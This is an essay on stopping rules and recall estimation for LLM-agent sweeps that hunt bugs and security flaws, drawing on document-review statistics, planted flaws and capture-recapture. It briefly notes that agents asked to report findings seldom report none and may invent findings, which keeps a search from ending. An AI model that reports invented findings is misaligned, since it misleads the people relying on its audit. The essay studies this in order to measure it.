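When instances are defined by what the code means, as most bugs and security flaws are, checking every entry in the ledger completes only the first stage. Listing whole files makes it hard to leave anything out, but judging that a file contains no bugs is much less reliable than judging that a single call is safe. Paina and colleagues' passes covered every file in scope, yet even the best configuration missed about four-fifths of the reference bugs. Listing individual calls, as BugStone does, makes each judgement easier but leaves out any flaw that no rule anticipates. OpenAI similarly warns that complete coverage by its own scanners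 means they scanned the files, not that they checked for every type of vulnerability.

Flaws that arise from interactions between places are even harder to list. An application with 300 files has 44,850 pairs of files, and some flaws involve three or more files. A call graph can narrow the list to pairs that exchange data, but it will miss connections that run through a database or a configuration file. Further passes may still find such flaws if the agents are allowed to look beyond their assigned places.

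## Stopping on a budget or after passes that find nothing new

A search can end when it has used up a fixed budget or when passes stop finding anything new. People probably use these two rules so often because each fits in one line of a prompt. A harness needs a budget even if it also uses the second rule, because that rule may never take effect.

### What a cap protects against

A cap limits the tokens, hours, agent sessions or passes a search may use, so that a faulty harness can't run forever. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for such faults in the source code of 6,549 agent projects. Their tool reported 74 loops that could keep calling models or tools with no effective limit, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. One of these loops ends only when the model stops requesting web searches. It adds each exchange to the next prompt, so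 the calls get longer and more expensive.

Popular agent frameworks include limits on turns or iterations, but Hou and colleagues note that developers leave them out, set them to ineffective values or attach them to the wrong loop. The last mistake is easy to make in a sweep because its loops are nested. For example, a limit of 50 turns per session doesn't stop a harness from starting more sessions.

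According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, one workflow run in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can start at most 1,000 agents, and a script can hand out at most 4,096 items in one call. A longer list produces an error, so the extra items don't go unchecked without anyone knowing. Users can add tighter limits in the prompt, such as "use 10k tokens" or "stop after 5 tries".

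Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) recommends a pilot on a small slice of the work before a large run, which gives a basis for setting the cap. The number of passes in each round, which covers all the material once, also matters. One repository in the benchmark by Paina and colleagues needs 90 passes per round, so a sweep of it would reach the 1,000-agent limit in the twelfth round, or well before that if separate agents check the findings.

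Reaching a cap is not evidence that the search is complete, because someone set the cap before the search began. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) makes the same point about loops in which one agent writes and another criticises, calling a round counter "fundamentally blind to content". The number of new findings in each of the last few passes is more informative. If the final pass before the cap added 40 findings, the search was clearly unfinished.

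### The loop, step by step

In June 2026, Anthropic described a workflow pattern called "loop until done" for jobs of unknown size. The harness keeps starting agents until a condition is met, such as no new findings. The example in Anthropic's documentation is a search for flaky tests, which fail on some runs and pass on others. The prompt includes the instruction to "stop once two rounds in a row find nothing new".

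Another example on the same page tells Claude to fix type errors until the type check passes or two rounds in a row make no progress. If the agents give up, the checker still lists the remaining errors, so the job is clearly unfinished. The search for flaky tests has no such list of what remains, so giving up looks the same as finishing.

The one-line instruction leaves most of the details open. A careful version of the loop would work like this:

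1. The harness starts with an empty list of known findings and a counter set to zero.
2. It runs a pass over the whole scope in a fresh session, or a full round if the material is divided. The agents return each finding with its file, its line numbers and a description of the cause.
3. It checks that the pass really finished. If not, it repeats the pass and leaves the counter alone.
4. It compares each finding with the known list and with the rest of the pass, and merges duplicates.
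5. Separate agents verify whatever is left.
6. The harness adds these findings to the known list, marked as confirmed or rejected.
7. If it has added a confirmed finding, it resets the counter to zero. Otherwise it adds one. The search ends when the counter reaches a chosen number, K, or when the harness hits its cap.

Rejected findings need to stay on the known list. Otherwise the same false finding can come back on every pass and get another chance of approval. If the verifier wrongly accepts it one time in ten, there is a 65% chance of the verifier accepting it at least once in ten passes.

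### Deciding whether a finding is new

In a sweep for calls to `send_mail`, two findings are the same if they have the same file name and position. Bugs are harder to compare, because two agents may describe the same one in different words and blame different lines. Paina and colleagues reuse their model judge here, again asking it whether one repair would resolve both. To limit the number of judgements, they first compute six quick-to-compute measures of similarity, including overlapping lines, similar descriptions and shared function names. A pair goes to the judge only if it scores high enough on at least one. In a test on 17,177 pairs, this filter passed 2.7% of them and lost no true match.

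Deduplication can cost more than the search. Merging ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna over the benchmark's 20 repositories reduced 27,737 findings to 7,472. The merging took 180,287 judgements and cost $1,007, while the runs cost about $150.

The test for whether two findings are the same has to fit the definition of an instance. If a faulty helper function makes 12 web addresses unsafe, one repair resolves all 12, so the harness will count one bug. But a team checking each address for past attacks needs the list of 12. Finding A may also match B, and B may match C, even though A and C need different repairs. Paina and colleagues merged all findings linked by such a chain, so a vague finding could join distinct bugs into one.

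Merging too much hides new instances and can end the search early. The search can also run too long if duplicates are left unmerged, because old findings then look new. This judge missed only 2.4% of true matches on average, but even that rate can prolong the search. At that rate, a pass that only repeats 100 known findings will appear to find nothing new just 9% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since the judge's errors all fell on three debatable pairs. It still makes sense to compare an apparently new finding with the most similar known ones a second time before resetting the counter.

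### What K empty passes show

If each pass detects an instance with probability p, independently of the other passes, then K passes all miss it with probability (1 − p)^K. This probability falls below 5% when K exceeds ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p when p is small.

Suppose that m instances remain, all equally hard to find and found independently. A pass finds none of them with probability (1 − p)^m, so K passes in a row are all empty with probability (1 − p)^(mK).

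| Detection probability | Chance that an instance survives two passes | Passes needed to bring this under 5% | Remaining instances needed to make two empty passes unlikely (under 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 29 | 15 |
| 0.02 | 96% | 149 | 75 |

Two empty passes in a row are decent evidence that not many instances remain, but a few could easily be left. If each remaining instance has a 2% chance of being found in a pass, two empty passes would be unlikely with 75 instances left, but would happen about two-thirds of the time with ten left.

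This calculation suits flaky tests because separate runs of a test suite can be close to independent. Anthropic mentions a test that fails in perhaps 1 run out of 50. If each round runs the suite once, the two-round rule would miss that test 96% of the time. A 95% chance of catching it would require 149 runs, though running a test suite costs much less than running an agent.

The probability that something is left also depends on how likely that was before the passes, which the formula doesn't include. Suppose a team thinks there is an even chance that exactly one more instance exists, and that each pass would have a 10% chance of finding it (p = 0.1). Two empty passes should lower the team's estimate only from 50% to 45%, while 29 would bring it under 5%.

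K should therefore be based on the hardest instance the team cares about. In the shell-command sweep, each pass has a 0.9 probability of detecting an easy instance, so two passes are enough. For the hard instances, where the input is stored in a database first, the probability is about 0.05, so 59 passes are needed. Some of those passes can find other new instances, since they also had a chance of detecting the hard one. A workable rule might be "at least 59 passes in total, of which the last two found nothing new".

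On the average repository in the benchmark, 59 audits would cost about $44 with GPT-5.6 Luna and about $3,500 with GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, excluding deduplication and verification. If that is too expensive, the team can try to raise p instead. If a pass devoted to stored input raised p from 0.05 to 0.2, 14 passes would be enough. A team that can't afford either option should at least say which kinds of instance it could easily miss under its stopping rule.

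### Why passes go quiet too early

All of this assumes that p is not close to zero. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) had agents repeatedly try to reproduce 100 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The first run succeeded on 56 and the second on 52, for a combined total of 63. A third attempt at the remaining 37 added one, and further attempts added none. The paper says that the set of successes had converged at that point, with 36 vulnerabilities still not reproduced.

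If every vulnerability had been equally hard, the first two runs together would have covered about 79. They covered only 63 because the agent succeeded on some cases nearly every time and on others almost never. At the average success rate of 54%, four passes should leave under 5% of cases unsolved, but 36% remained. An average detection probability is therefore a bad basis for choosing K. A miss is a sign that the instance may be hard, so the next pass is likely to miss it too.

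Passes that share a model and a prompt also share their blind spots. Paina and colleagues compared nine GPT-5.6 Luna runs with runs of other models. When all nine Luna runs had found a reference bug, another model found it 87% of the time. When none had, another model found it only 5% of the time, compared with the 12–17% expected from chance agreement within each type of bug. Switching models finds some bugs that the first model keeps missing, but different models tend to miss the same ones.

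The parts of a harness that all runs share can also create blind spots. In this benchmark, every run grouped the files the same way and used the same written introduction to the project. Agents could open files outside their group, but a bug that is visible only when two files from different groups are read together might still be hard to find in every run.

The remedy is for the harness to vary the passes by changing the model, the starting point, or the order and grouping of the files. For the shell-command sweep, one pass could follow user input forwards from each web form and another could work backwards from each command. Suppose a pass has a 2% chance of finding a particular instance under one set-up and a 50% chance under another. Ten passes with the first set-up would miss the instance 82% of the time, while five passes with each would miss it only 3% of the time. Since nobody knows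 in advance which set-up suits which instance, the rule should require empty passes from every set-up.

*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) gives some support for using models from different vendors. Models from four vendors together found all five errors planted in a set of documents. But the documents had only 114 lines, so the test was easy.

An agent that has seen the earlier findings may also anchor on them and look for similar ones in the same places. Anthropic recommends a reviewer with fresh context for code reviews because the first agent's reasoning won't influence it, but gives no measurements. If anchoring is a problem, new findings will cluster around old ones, and a pass without the list will find things that passes with the list missed. A safer design keeps the list in the harness, hidden from the agent, and removes duplicates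 afterwards, though this means more repeated findings to compare.

Not showing agents the list of known findings makes it easier to spot a failed pass. In the benchmark, an average of 57% of a Luna run's findings also appeared in another run. A pass that works properly on well-searched material should therefore repeat many known findings, as the third pass of the shell-command sweep did with ten. If a pass reports nothing where earlier passes reported dozens of findings, it probably failed.

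A pass that finds nothing may have crashed. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code workflow that reaches the account's usage limit can pause and wait in an interactive session, but in a non-interactive one the affected agents fail. A script that drops failed results and stops after two empty rounds would then end the search as if it had succeeded. The search can also end too early if verifiers crash and the harness treats unverified findings as rejected. Claude Code's built-in web research workflow avoids this by listing claims it couldn't check as unverified. A sweep should likewise wait until every new finding has a verdict before updating its count of empty rounds. The harness should also confirm that each session ended normally and that its tool record shows it opened the assigned files.

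Changes to the material weaken the rule too. Calboreanu reports a real audit that continued until a full round was clean, meaning it found no errors. Claude agents checked 7,152 lines of instructions for a system of seven agents, and the errors they found were fixed after each round. The nine rounds found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 errors. Stopping after the fourth, when the count had dropped to 2, would have missed 14 of the 51 errors. Some of the later errors may have come from the repairs, and the audit's scope also grew, so the counts don't describe repeated searches of fixed material. Calboreanu stopped after one clean round because another would have been expensive, but recommends two for anyone repeating the method. The clean rounds should come after the last repair, since earlier ones tested a different version.

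### Why passes may never come up empty

An agent asked to report findings seldom reports none, much as agents edit code that has no bugs left to fix. If every finding counts, invented ones can indefinitely reset the count of passes that find nothing new. The usual sign of this problem is a falling share of confirmed findings, and counting only confirmed findings fixes it.

Verifying findings can cost far more than producing them. Paina and colleagues used a panel of model judges that cost $0.86 per finding, while GPT-5.6 Luna produced findings for about half a cent each. Verification is also imperfect. One of the researchers graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts and judged 34 to be false. The panel had reached a verdict on 28 of those 34 and confirmed nine. With such a lenient verifier, a search could keep adding confirmed findings even after it had found every real instance.

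Some searches also steadily produce new findings for a long time. Between the sixth and tenth Luna runs, the number of distinct findings rose from 5,689 to 7,472, or about 18 per repository per run. Nobody verified them all, so some were surely false. But at that rate, a loop set to stop after two empty passes would run until it hit its cap.

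## Measuring directly what was missed

A run of empty passes shows only that one kind of search has stopped finding things. To learn what it missed, a team needs evidence from outside that search. The team can check a random sample of what the search passed over, or plant examples of what it is looking for and count how many the search finds. It can also run the search on an old version of the code and compare the findings with flaws disclosed since.

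### Checking a sample of what the search passed over

Lawyers often have to find every document relevant to a case in a collection too large to read. They estimate how many they have missed from the *elusion rate*, the share of relevant documents among those the search rejected or never examined. To estimate this rate, they carefully check a random sample of those documents and count the relevant ones.

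Suppose a sweep of a large codebase has found 90 functions with a real flaw and passed over 10,000 others. The team picks 1,000 of the 10,000 at random, and a security engineer finds no flaws in them. If the elusion rate, the share of passed-over functions that are flawed, were e, this would happen with probability (1 − e)^1000, which is below 5% once e exceeds about 0.3%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the elusion rate is no higher than about 0.3%. In general, n clean checks give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

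An elusion rate of 0.3% would mean 30 missed flaws among the 10,000 functions, so recall may be only 90 out of 120, or 75%. An exact calculation, which allows for the sample being a tenth of the pool, gives 28 missed flaws and 76%. A thousand clean checks therefore can't rule out that the search missed about a quarter of the flaws. If the sample had contained one flaw, the bound would have been about 4.7/n, or 47 missed flaws.

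Searches with the same elusion rate can have very different recall. With 900 flaws found instead of 90, a bound of 30 missed flaws would put recall at 97% or more. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) gives an example of two searches that both stop when 2% of the unread documents are relevant. The search with the better ranking stops sooner and leaves more documents unread, so it misses more relevant ones.

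High recall takes many more checks to establish. For the sweep with 90 flaws found and 10,000 functions passed over, the numbers are:

| Recall to establish with 95% confidence | Most flaws that may remain | Random checks needed, all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30 | about 920 |
| 80% | 22 | about 1,220 |
| 90% | 10 | about 2,380 |
| 95% | 4 | about 4,510 |
| 99% | 0 | 9,500 |

At five minutes a check, showing 95% recall would take about 375 hours. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no cleverer sampling method can avoid most of this work. To rule out m or more missed instances among N items, a method needs on the order of N/m checks, even if it chooses each item based on earlier results. For five missed flaws among 10,000 functions, with error rates of 5%, the minimum is 1,800 checks on average. The result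 applies to methods whose guarantee holds wherever the flaws are. Checking the most suspicious code first may find more flaws per hour, but those checks aren't a random sample, so they can't support the bound.

They also prove that checking the findings, however carefully, cannot usefully bound how much the search missed, because the checks would give the same results whether the items it passed over were all clean or all flawed.

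The sample also has to come from everything in scope that the search did not report, including material that never reached the ledger. For example, a sample of the rejected candidates in Wu and colleagues' Pillow scan could not have revealed the 14 known vulnerabilities that were never listed as candidates.

### Checking one item at a time

A fixed sample of 1,000 takes the same work to review whether the search did well or badly. With Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a rule for deciding between two actions, the team instead examines items one at a time. It chooses an elusion rate at which it would keep searching, say 5%, and a rate at which it would stop, say 1%. It also sets the risk it will accept for each wrong decision, here 5%.

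The team keeps a running ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the elusion rate is 5%, divided by their probability if it is 1%. The ratio starts at 1. A clean item multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and an instance multiplies it by 5. The team ends the sweep if the ratio falls to 1/19 and sends the agents back if it rises to 19. Between those limits, the team checks another item. The 19 is 0.95/0.05, which comes from the error rates.

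Bringing the ratio down to 1/19 takes 72 clean checks in a row, since ln 19 / ln(0.99/0.95) is about 71.4. Each instance adds ln 5 / ln(0.99/0.95), or about 39, to the number of clean checks required.

| Instances met so far | End the sweep once clean checks reach | Send the agents back if clean checks number at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | – |
| 1 | 111 | – |
| 2 | 150 | 6 |
| 3 | 189 | 45 |
| 4 | 228 | 84 |

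On average, the test takes about 107 checks if the elusion rate is 1% and about 64 if it is 5%. A fixed sample with the same two error rates needs 181 checks, and the search passes if the sample contains at most four instances. A smaller fixed test passes the search only if 59 random items are all clean. It too has only a 5% chance of passing a search with an elusion rate of 5%, but it would fail a search with a rate of 1% about 45% of the time.

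The two rates have to suit the size of the pool. In the sweep that passed over 10,000 functions, an elusion rate of 1% would mean 100 missed flaws, more than the 90 it found, so the team could end the sweep with a recall of only 47%. Testing 0.3% against 0.1% would be more useful there, because those rates correspond to recall of 75% and 90%. That test needs about 1,470 checks if none of them finds a flaw, and each flaw found adds about 550 more.

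### Why a test can't simply be repeated until it passes

A team whose sample contains an instance will usually run another pass and then test again. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, describe this as a common way to end document reviews. Reviewers sample the unread documents, go back to work if they find anything relevant, and repeat until a sample contains nothing relevant. This process is more likely to stop when a lucky sample makes the search look better than it is.

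Suppose the team uses the 59-check test and its extra passes leave the elusion rate at 5%. Each new sample has a 4.8% chance of being clean. The chance that at least one is clean rises to 22% after five attempts and 39% after ten. By the twentieth attempt, the search has probably passed the test, and the team will report 95% confidence that the elusion rate is below 5%.

The same thing happens when a team keeps updating an estimate and stops the first time the estimate looks good enough. Lewis and colleagues show this with a collection in which every document is relevant and the goal is to find half of them. If the team hides ten documents as a test set and stops when it has found five of them, it stops on average after finding 45% of the collection.

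Testing the same sample again is even worse. If a sample reveals a flaw and the team changes its prompt to catch such flaws, the next pass will probably do well on that sample whether or not it does well elsewhere. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require fresh checks for every new round. The team can still use the old checks to improve the search, but no longer to certify it.

Risk accumulates across attempts even with fresh samples, so the team also has to divide its 5% risk among the attempts before it starts. It could allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and halve the allowance for each test after that. To rule out an elusion rate of 5%, the first three samples would then need 72, 86 and 99 clean items. Each further attempt needs only 13 or 14 more checks than the one before, and the total risk never exceeds 5%, however many attempts the team makes.

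Wald's test lets the team look at the results after every item because its two limits already account for the repeated looks. But the guarantee covers only one run of the test on an unchanging pool. If the agents resume searching because of the result and find more instances, the next test is a new attempt and needs its own share of the risk.

A confidence sequence gives the team more freedom over when to stop within a single round. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, define it as a series of ranges, one after each check, that with 95% probability all contain the true value. The team can stop at any point, for any reason, and report the latest range. In the paper's example, someone draws balls from an urn with 650 green and 350 red. After 61 balls, the ranges for the two colours no longer overlap, so the person can stop and report with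 95% confidence that most of the balls are green.

To build the ranges, the team starts with a guess that gives some probability to every possible number of instances in the pool. It updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule after each check. A number drops out of the range when its probability falls to a twentieth of its starting value or less. The guarantee holds even if the guess was poor, but a poor guess widens the range.

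That can matter a lot when instances are rare. After 1,000 clean checks in a pool of 10,000, a guess that every number from 0 to 10,000 is equally likely gives an upper limit of 93 missed flaws. A guess centred on one flaw per thousand functions gives 34. The limit from a sample fixed at 1,000 in advance was 28, so with a sensible guess, being free to stop at any time raises the limit only slightly. *Confidence Sequences for Evaluating One-Phase Technology-Assisted Review* (Lewis, Gray and Noel, 2023) applies the method to document review.

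### How document reviewers certify recall

Stopping rules for document review usually aim at a recall target. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) traces this target, which sometimes comes with a statistical guarantee, to the duty to disclose relevant documents to the other side in a lawsuit. Courts have punished parties that missed their stated targets. In a typical review, a program ranks the unread documents by apparent relevance, people read the top of the list, and the program uses their verdicts to rank the rest again.

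Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman proposed a target method. Before the review, someone checks random documents until they find ten relevant ones. The reviewers then work without knowing which ten these are, and stop when they have found them all. If recall were only 70%, the chance of having found all ten would be 0.7^10, or under 3%. Cormack and Grossman claimed 95% confidence of 70% recall, but Lewis and colleagues show that the method gives 74% recall at the same confidence.

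They extend the method to any recall target and any number of hidden documents. The table shows how many the reviewers must find to be 95% confident of 80% recall:

| Relevant documents hidden | Number to find before stopping | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

This avoids the repeated-testing problem because the team decides in advance which event will end the review, and the calculation applies to that event. A larger hidden set also makes the review less likely to run far past its target. In one of nine simulated reviews of news stories, the worst of 100 runs took 14 times as much work with 14 hidden documents as with 30.

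A sweep of code could take many checks and might never finish. If 120 of about 10,000 functions are flawed, finding ten flawed ones at random takes about 840 checks. A document review is certain to reach all ten eventually, since people can read to the end of the list. An agent might never recognise one of the hidden flaws however long it runs, so the harness still needs a cap. If the agent hit the cap with three of the ten unfound, the team would at least know that recall is probably poor.

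Cormack and Grossman's knee method needs no sample. It plots the number of relevant documents found against the number read, finds the point where the curve bends, and stops when the slope after the bend is much flatter than before it. The method offers no guarantee, because the curve can flatten even when many relevant documents remain.

In Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's method, reviewers instead start drawing unread documents at random once the ranked search seems to have stopped finding relevant ones. After each draw, the program works out the smallest number of relevant documents that would have to remain for recall to be below target. It then calculates how likely the sample would be to contain so few relevant documents if that many remained. The review ends when this probability falls below 5%. In the sweep with 90 flaws found, a target of 95% means ruling out five or more missed flaws,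 which takes the same 4,510 clean checks as before.

The effort depends heavily on how rare the instances are. In one of their test collections, the reviewers had found 45 of 47 relevant documents, with 5,029 still unread. Confirming 95% recall meant ruling out three or more relevant documents among the unread ones, which would take checking nearly 3,200 of them and finding none relevant.

Across 21 collections, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rule missed its 95% target in 3.3% of simulated runs and saved 15% of the reading on average. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row saved 41% but missed the target in 39% of runs. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen concede that they did not formally correct for testing after every document, although the error rate stayed close to 5% in their simulations of the random checks.

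Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, tested 15 stopping methods in simulated reviews of 81 collections. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rule was the only one that never missed its target, but it was cautious. After reaching the target, reviewers went on to read 23% to 37% of the remaining documents, depending on the target. The extended target method missed an 80% target in about 1% of runs and higher targets almost never, but the simulation didn't count the effort of finding the hidden documents. One of the researchers co-invented Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rule, though the team has published its code and raw simulation data.

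The rules that stop once the search finds few new relevant documents did badly. The knee method reached 90% recall on average, but in the worst tenth of runs it reached 36% or less. Stopping after a fixed number of irrelevant documents in a row, which is similar to stopping after empty passes, reached only 34% on average. Repke and colleagues found that discovery often stalls and then resumes. They suspect that the ranking program gets stuck on one kind of document until it finds a new cluster.

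### When a language model does the screening

Repke and colleagues simulated reviews using human verdicts, so their results don't show how these rules perform when a language model judges the documents. In principle, the calculation from a random sample is the same whoever did the search, but it relies on the checker recognising every instance in the sample.

Recent results cast doubt on that assumption for both models and people. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), two runs of GPT-5.4 and two human workflows all reached recall of 82–83% when they sorted studies by title and abstract. The true figures may be lower, because the researchers confirmed eligibility only for studies that had advanced to the next stage of the review. They recommend human supervision rather than letting a model exclude studies alone. *SESR-Eval* (2025),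 a dataset for testing LLM screeners, suggests that a useful screener should have recall above 95% and precision around 50%.

If a checker recognises 83% of the instances it sees, 1,000 clean checks support an upper bound of 3.6 missed instances per thousand instead of 3. In the sweep with 90 flaws found, that would lower the guaranteed recall from 75% to 71%. This small correction assumes that the checker misses instances at the same rate everywhere. A model that checks its own rejects will do much worse, because it has already judged those items clean once. Different models also tend to miss the same bugs, so the checks should involve a method the search didn't use, such as a specialist reading the code or a test that tries to trigger the flaw.

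Many published reviews don't let readers judge any of this. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 96 research reviews in which software excluded studies that no person had looked at, and 57 of them did not state their stopping rule. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (2024) argues that reviewers who stop early should be able to say how confident they are that they reached a given recall.

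### Planting known instances

Random checks take a lot of work when instances are rare. In the 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting errors in software and counting how many the testers find, which takes less work.

Suppose a team plants 40 flaws in a copy of its code, and the agents find 30 of them along with 90 real ones. If the agents found the same share of the real flaws as of the planted ones, 75%, there are 90/0.75 = 120 real flaws in all, and 30 of them are still unfound. With only 40 planted flaws, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%, which puts the total number of real flaws between roughly 105 and 150.

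Planting flaws takes much less work than checking 1,000 functions, and it gives an estimate of recall, whereas a clean sample gives only a lower limit. Planting 400 flaws and finding 300 would narrow the range to about 114–128. But the calculation assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones, and planting more of them doesn't test this. If the search finds 75% of the planted flaws but only half of the real ones, there are 180 real flaws, well outside both ranges.

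Planted flaws are often easier to find than real ones. Someone who needs 40 of them quickly will tend to write short, familiar mistakes that fit inside one function. The real flaws still in the code have survived code review, testing and perhaps earlier sweeps, which remove the easy ones first. A planted flaw may look out of place beside the surrounding code, or show up as a recent change in the version history, which a coding agent can read. If a language model writes the flaws, it may produce the kinds that it and similar models know best.

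Real flaws can also depend on rules that exist only inside one company. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) argue in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* that tests built from invented or publicly known vulnerabilities cover standard mistakes but leave out errors in a company's own permission system or misuse of its internal libraries.

The two Airbnb researchers instead used the company's own past vulnerabilities. Outside researchers, hired testers and staff had reported these flaws, and engineers had confirmed and fixed them. For each flaw, the two researchers restored the code to just before the fix, when the flaw must still have been present, and asked an agent to review it without telling it what to look for. Another agent judged whether acting on the findings would have dealt with the known flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, finding 69% of 49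 flaws, with a range of 56–81%.

They also showed agents the original code change that had introduced each of 40 flaws. GPT-5.5 did best on that task and found 57% of the flaws, but only after a round of prompt tuning that may have fitted the prompt to these cases.

A team can use its own past flaws in the same way, by restoring old versions or by undoing old fixes in a copy of the current code. These flaws are more realistic than invented ones, but somebody managed to find them, so recall on them is probably higher than on flaws nobody has noticed. A good score on planted flaws probably overstates recall for the same reason. A bad score is more informative, because a search that misses easy planted flaws is almost certainly missing real ones.

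### Scoring against flaws disclosed later

A team can also test its search on an old version of a program and check the results against the flaws reported since. The PROBE benchmark does this for ordinary bugs. Wu and colleagues did it for security flaws in their wolfSSL scans. They took version 5.8.4 and collected 68 vulnerabilities named in the release notes of the next three versions. They could trace 64 of these to specific places in the old code. They ran BugStone with two models and the three other scanning systems with one model each.

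| System | Model | Later-fixed flaws found, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| BugStone | gpt-5-mini | 33 |
| BugStone | gpt-5-mini and Kimi-K2.5 combined | 35 |
| OpenAI's Codex security scan | GPT-5.5 | 22 |
| Anthropic's reference harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 |
| Visa's Vulnerability Agentic Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 |
| All systems combined | | 43 |
| Found by none | | 21 |

The best single configuration found 52% of the flaws, and all the configurations together found 67%. BugStone found 35 flaws and the other three systems added eight, so weaker systems can still contribute. BugStone's two runs produced 103 and 70 findings, compared with 52 from the Codex scan and no more than 26 from each of the other two systems. These figures describe one library and are a poor guide to how the systems would rank elsewhere.

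A small reference set can be badly misleading. Wu and colleagues first scored the systems on only nine flaws, which came from Anthropic's disclosure program for its Mythos model. The Anthropic and Visa systems found none of the nine, but on the larger set of 64 flaws they found 15 and 3, respectively. Even the larger set leaves considerable uncertainty, since BugStone's score of 33 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to 63%.

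The loose matching by function was fairly accurate, agreeing with human judgments on 59 of 63 cases that people had already judged by hand. Two of the four errors credited one of the other systems with finding a flaw it hadn't identified.

This kind of score comes too late to decide when to stop the sweep it measures, because flaws may take months or years to come out. But it can help a team judge the next sweep. The team can run its current harness on a year-old version of the code, measure what share of the flaws disclosed since then it finds, and use that as a rough estimate of recall on today's code. Those flaws should have become public after the model's training data ends, because otherwise the model may have memorized them. The result will also probably overstate recall if similar tools found the disclosed flaws, which is increasingly common as more flaws are found with AI.

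The 21 flaws that no system found also show why the choice of checker matters. If a team had used these same systems to check a random sample of the functions they had passed over, it would probably have recorded any functions containing those flaws as clean, and a larger sample would only have made the team more confident in the wrong answer.

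## Estimating what remains from the overlap between runs

A team that has run the same search several times can estimate what remains from the overlap between the runs, much as capture-recapture estimates the size of an animal population from the overlap between catches. This requires only a few short formulas and a record of which runs reported which findings, whereas randomly checking what a search passed over takes a lot of work.

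### Two proofreaders

The mathematician George Pólya described the simplest case in the 1970s. One proofreader finds *a* errors in a text, another finds *b*, and *c* of the errors are on both lists. Pólya estimated the total number of errors as *ab/c*.

Klazar (2026) derives the estimate in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. Suppose a text contains N errors, and two proofreaders notice each one with probabilities p and q. The first then finds about pN errors and the second about qN. If they work independently, they both notice a given error with probability pq, so their lists share about pqN errors. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives N, because the unknown p and q cancel. For example, if the proofreaders find 30 and 24 errors, with 18 in common, the text probably contains about 40. Together they have found 36, so about four remain.

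Klazar proves that for proofreaders like these the estimate becomes reliable as the number of errors grows, but the proven bound is very conservative. If each proofreader catches half the errors, the bound guarantees an estimate within 20% of the truth, 95% of the time, only for texts with at least about 34,000 errors. By the usual formula for sampling error, about 100 errors should be enough.

The method worked less well on the shell-command sweep. The first pass produced 12 findings and the second produced 11, with 7 in common, so the estimated total is 12 × 11 / 7, or about 19. The team had 16 distinct findings and would have expected about three more, but seven real instances were still unfound.

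The estimate was too low because Pólya's argument assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose an application has 20 instances, and each pass has a 90% chance of reporting each of the ten easy ones and a 5% chance of reporting each of the ten hard ones. Each pass reports 9.5 instances on average, and two passes share about 8.1, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives about 11 instances instead of 20. In general, it gives roughly N/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the detection probabilities divided by their mean.

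The searchers also have to work independently. If the second agent anchors on the first one's list, the estimate is likely to be too low. If the harness steers the second agent towards places the first neglected, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. Two passes that divide the files between them share no findings, so the formula divides by zero. A harness that deliberately varies its passes should therefore combine one pass from each set-up and treat them as a single run.

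Finally, the team has to recognise when two findings are the same. If it misses a tenth of the true matches, the estimated total rises by about 11%. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) compares 24 combinations of model and agent software on one production codebase and describes matching as the hardest part of scaling up the study. At one stage, 84 groups of reports looked like new flaws, but an audit identified only 27 new flaws among them. The other reports repeated 55 flaws already on the list.

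### Using more than two runs

With more runs, the team can count how many of them reported each finding. Singletons are findings that exactly one run reported, and doubletons are findings that exactly two reported. The standard estimator for such counts is Chao2, named after the statistician Anne Chao:

Estimated total = S + ((m − 1)/m) × f1² / (2 × f2)

Here m is the number of runs, S is the number of distinct findings, and f1 and f2 are the numbers of singletons and doubletons. The second term estimates how many findings no run has reported yet. It uses only the rarest findings because they are the most like the ones still missing. When there are two runs with the same number of findings, the formula equals ab/c.

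The formula comes from a model of repeated searching. If each run detects an instance with probability p, all m runs miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. Exactly one run reports it with probability mp(1 − p)^(m − 1), and exactly two do with probability (m(m − 1)/2)p²(1 − p)^(m − 2). Adding each of these probabilities over all instances gives the expected numbers of missed instances, singletons and doubletons, respectively. If p is the same for every instance, the expected number missed exactly equals the second term of the formula, with f1 and f2 at their expected values.

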